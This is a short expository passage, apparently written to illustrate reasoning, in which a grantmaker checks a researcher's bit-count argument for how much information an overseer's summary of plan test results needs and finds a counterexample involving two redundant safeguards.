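The grantmaker can check the 18-bit figure by hand. Suppose a plan has passed exactly 10 tests, and the overseer learns that one result was wrong. The plan should be rejected if the wrong result was a pass, since that leaves nine passes, and approved if it was a fail, since that makes eleven. To get every such case right, the overseer must be able to tell from the summary exactly which 10 tests the plan passed. There are 184,756 possibilities and 17 bits can distinguish only 131,072, so the summary needs at least 18 bits.

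The grantmaker could then ask an AI model to find a counterexample to the new definition. Suppose the document describes a risk and two safeguards, each enough to remove it. If one safeguard fails, the other still works, so the plan should be approved. A summary that leaves out the risk and both safeguards therefore still counts as faithful. The researcher's repair works only when there is a single safeguard.

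The problem isn't a reason to refuse her a renewal, since her report was precise enough for someone else to find it quickly. But a current AI model could have written the report, including its best lines, so the grantmaker should call her, describe the case with two safeguards and ask what she would change. She might suggest allowing for any two facts to be wrong, then notice that this fix would also fail if there were a third safeguard.
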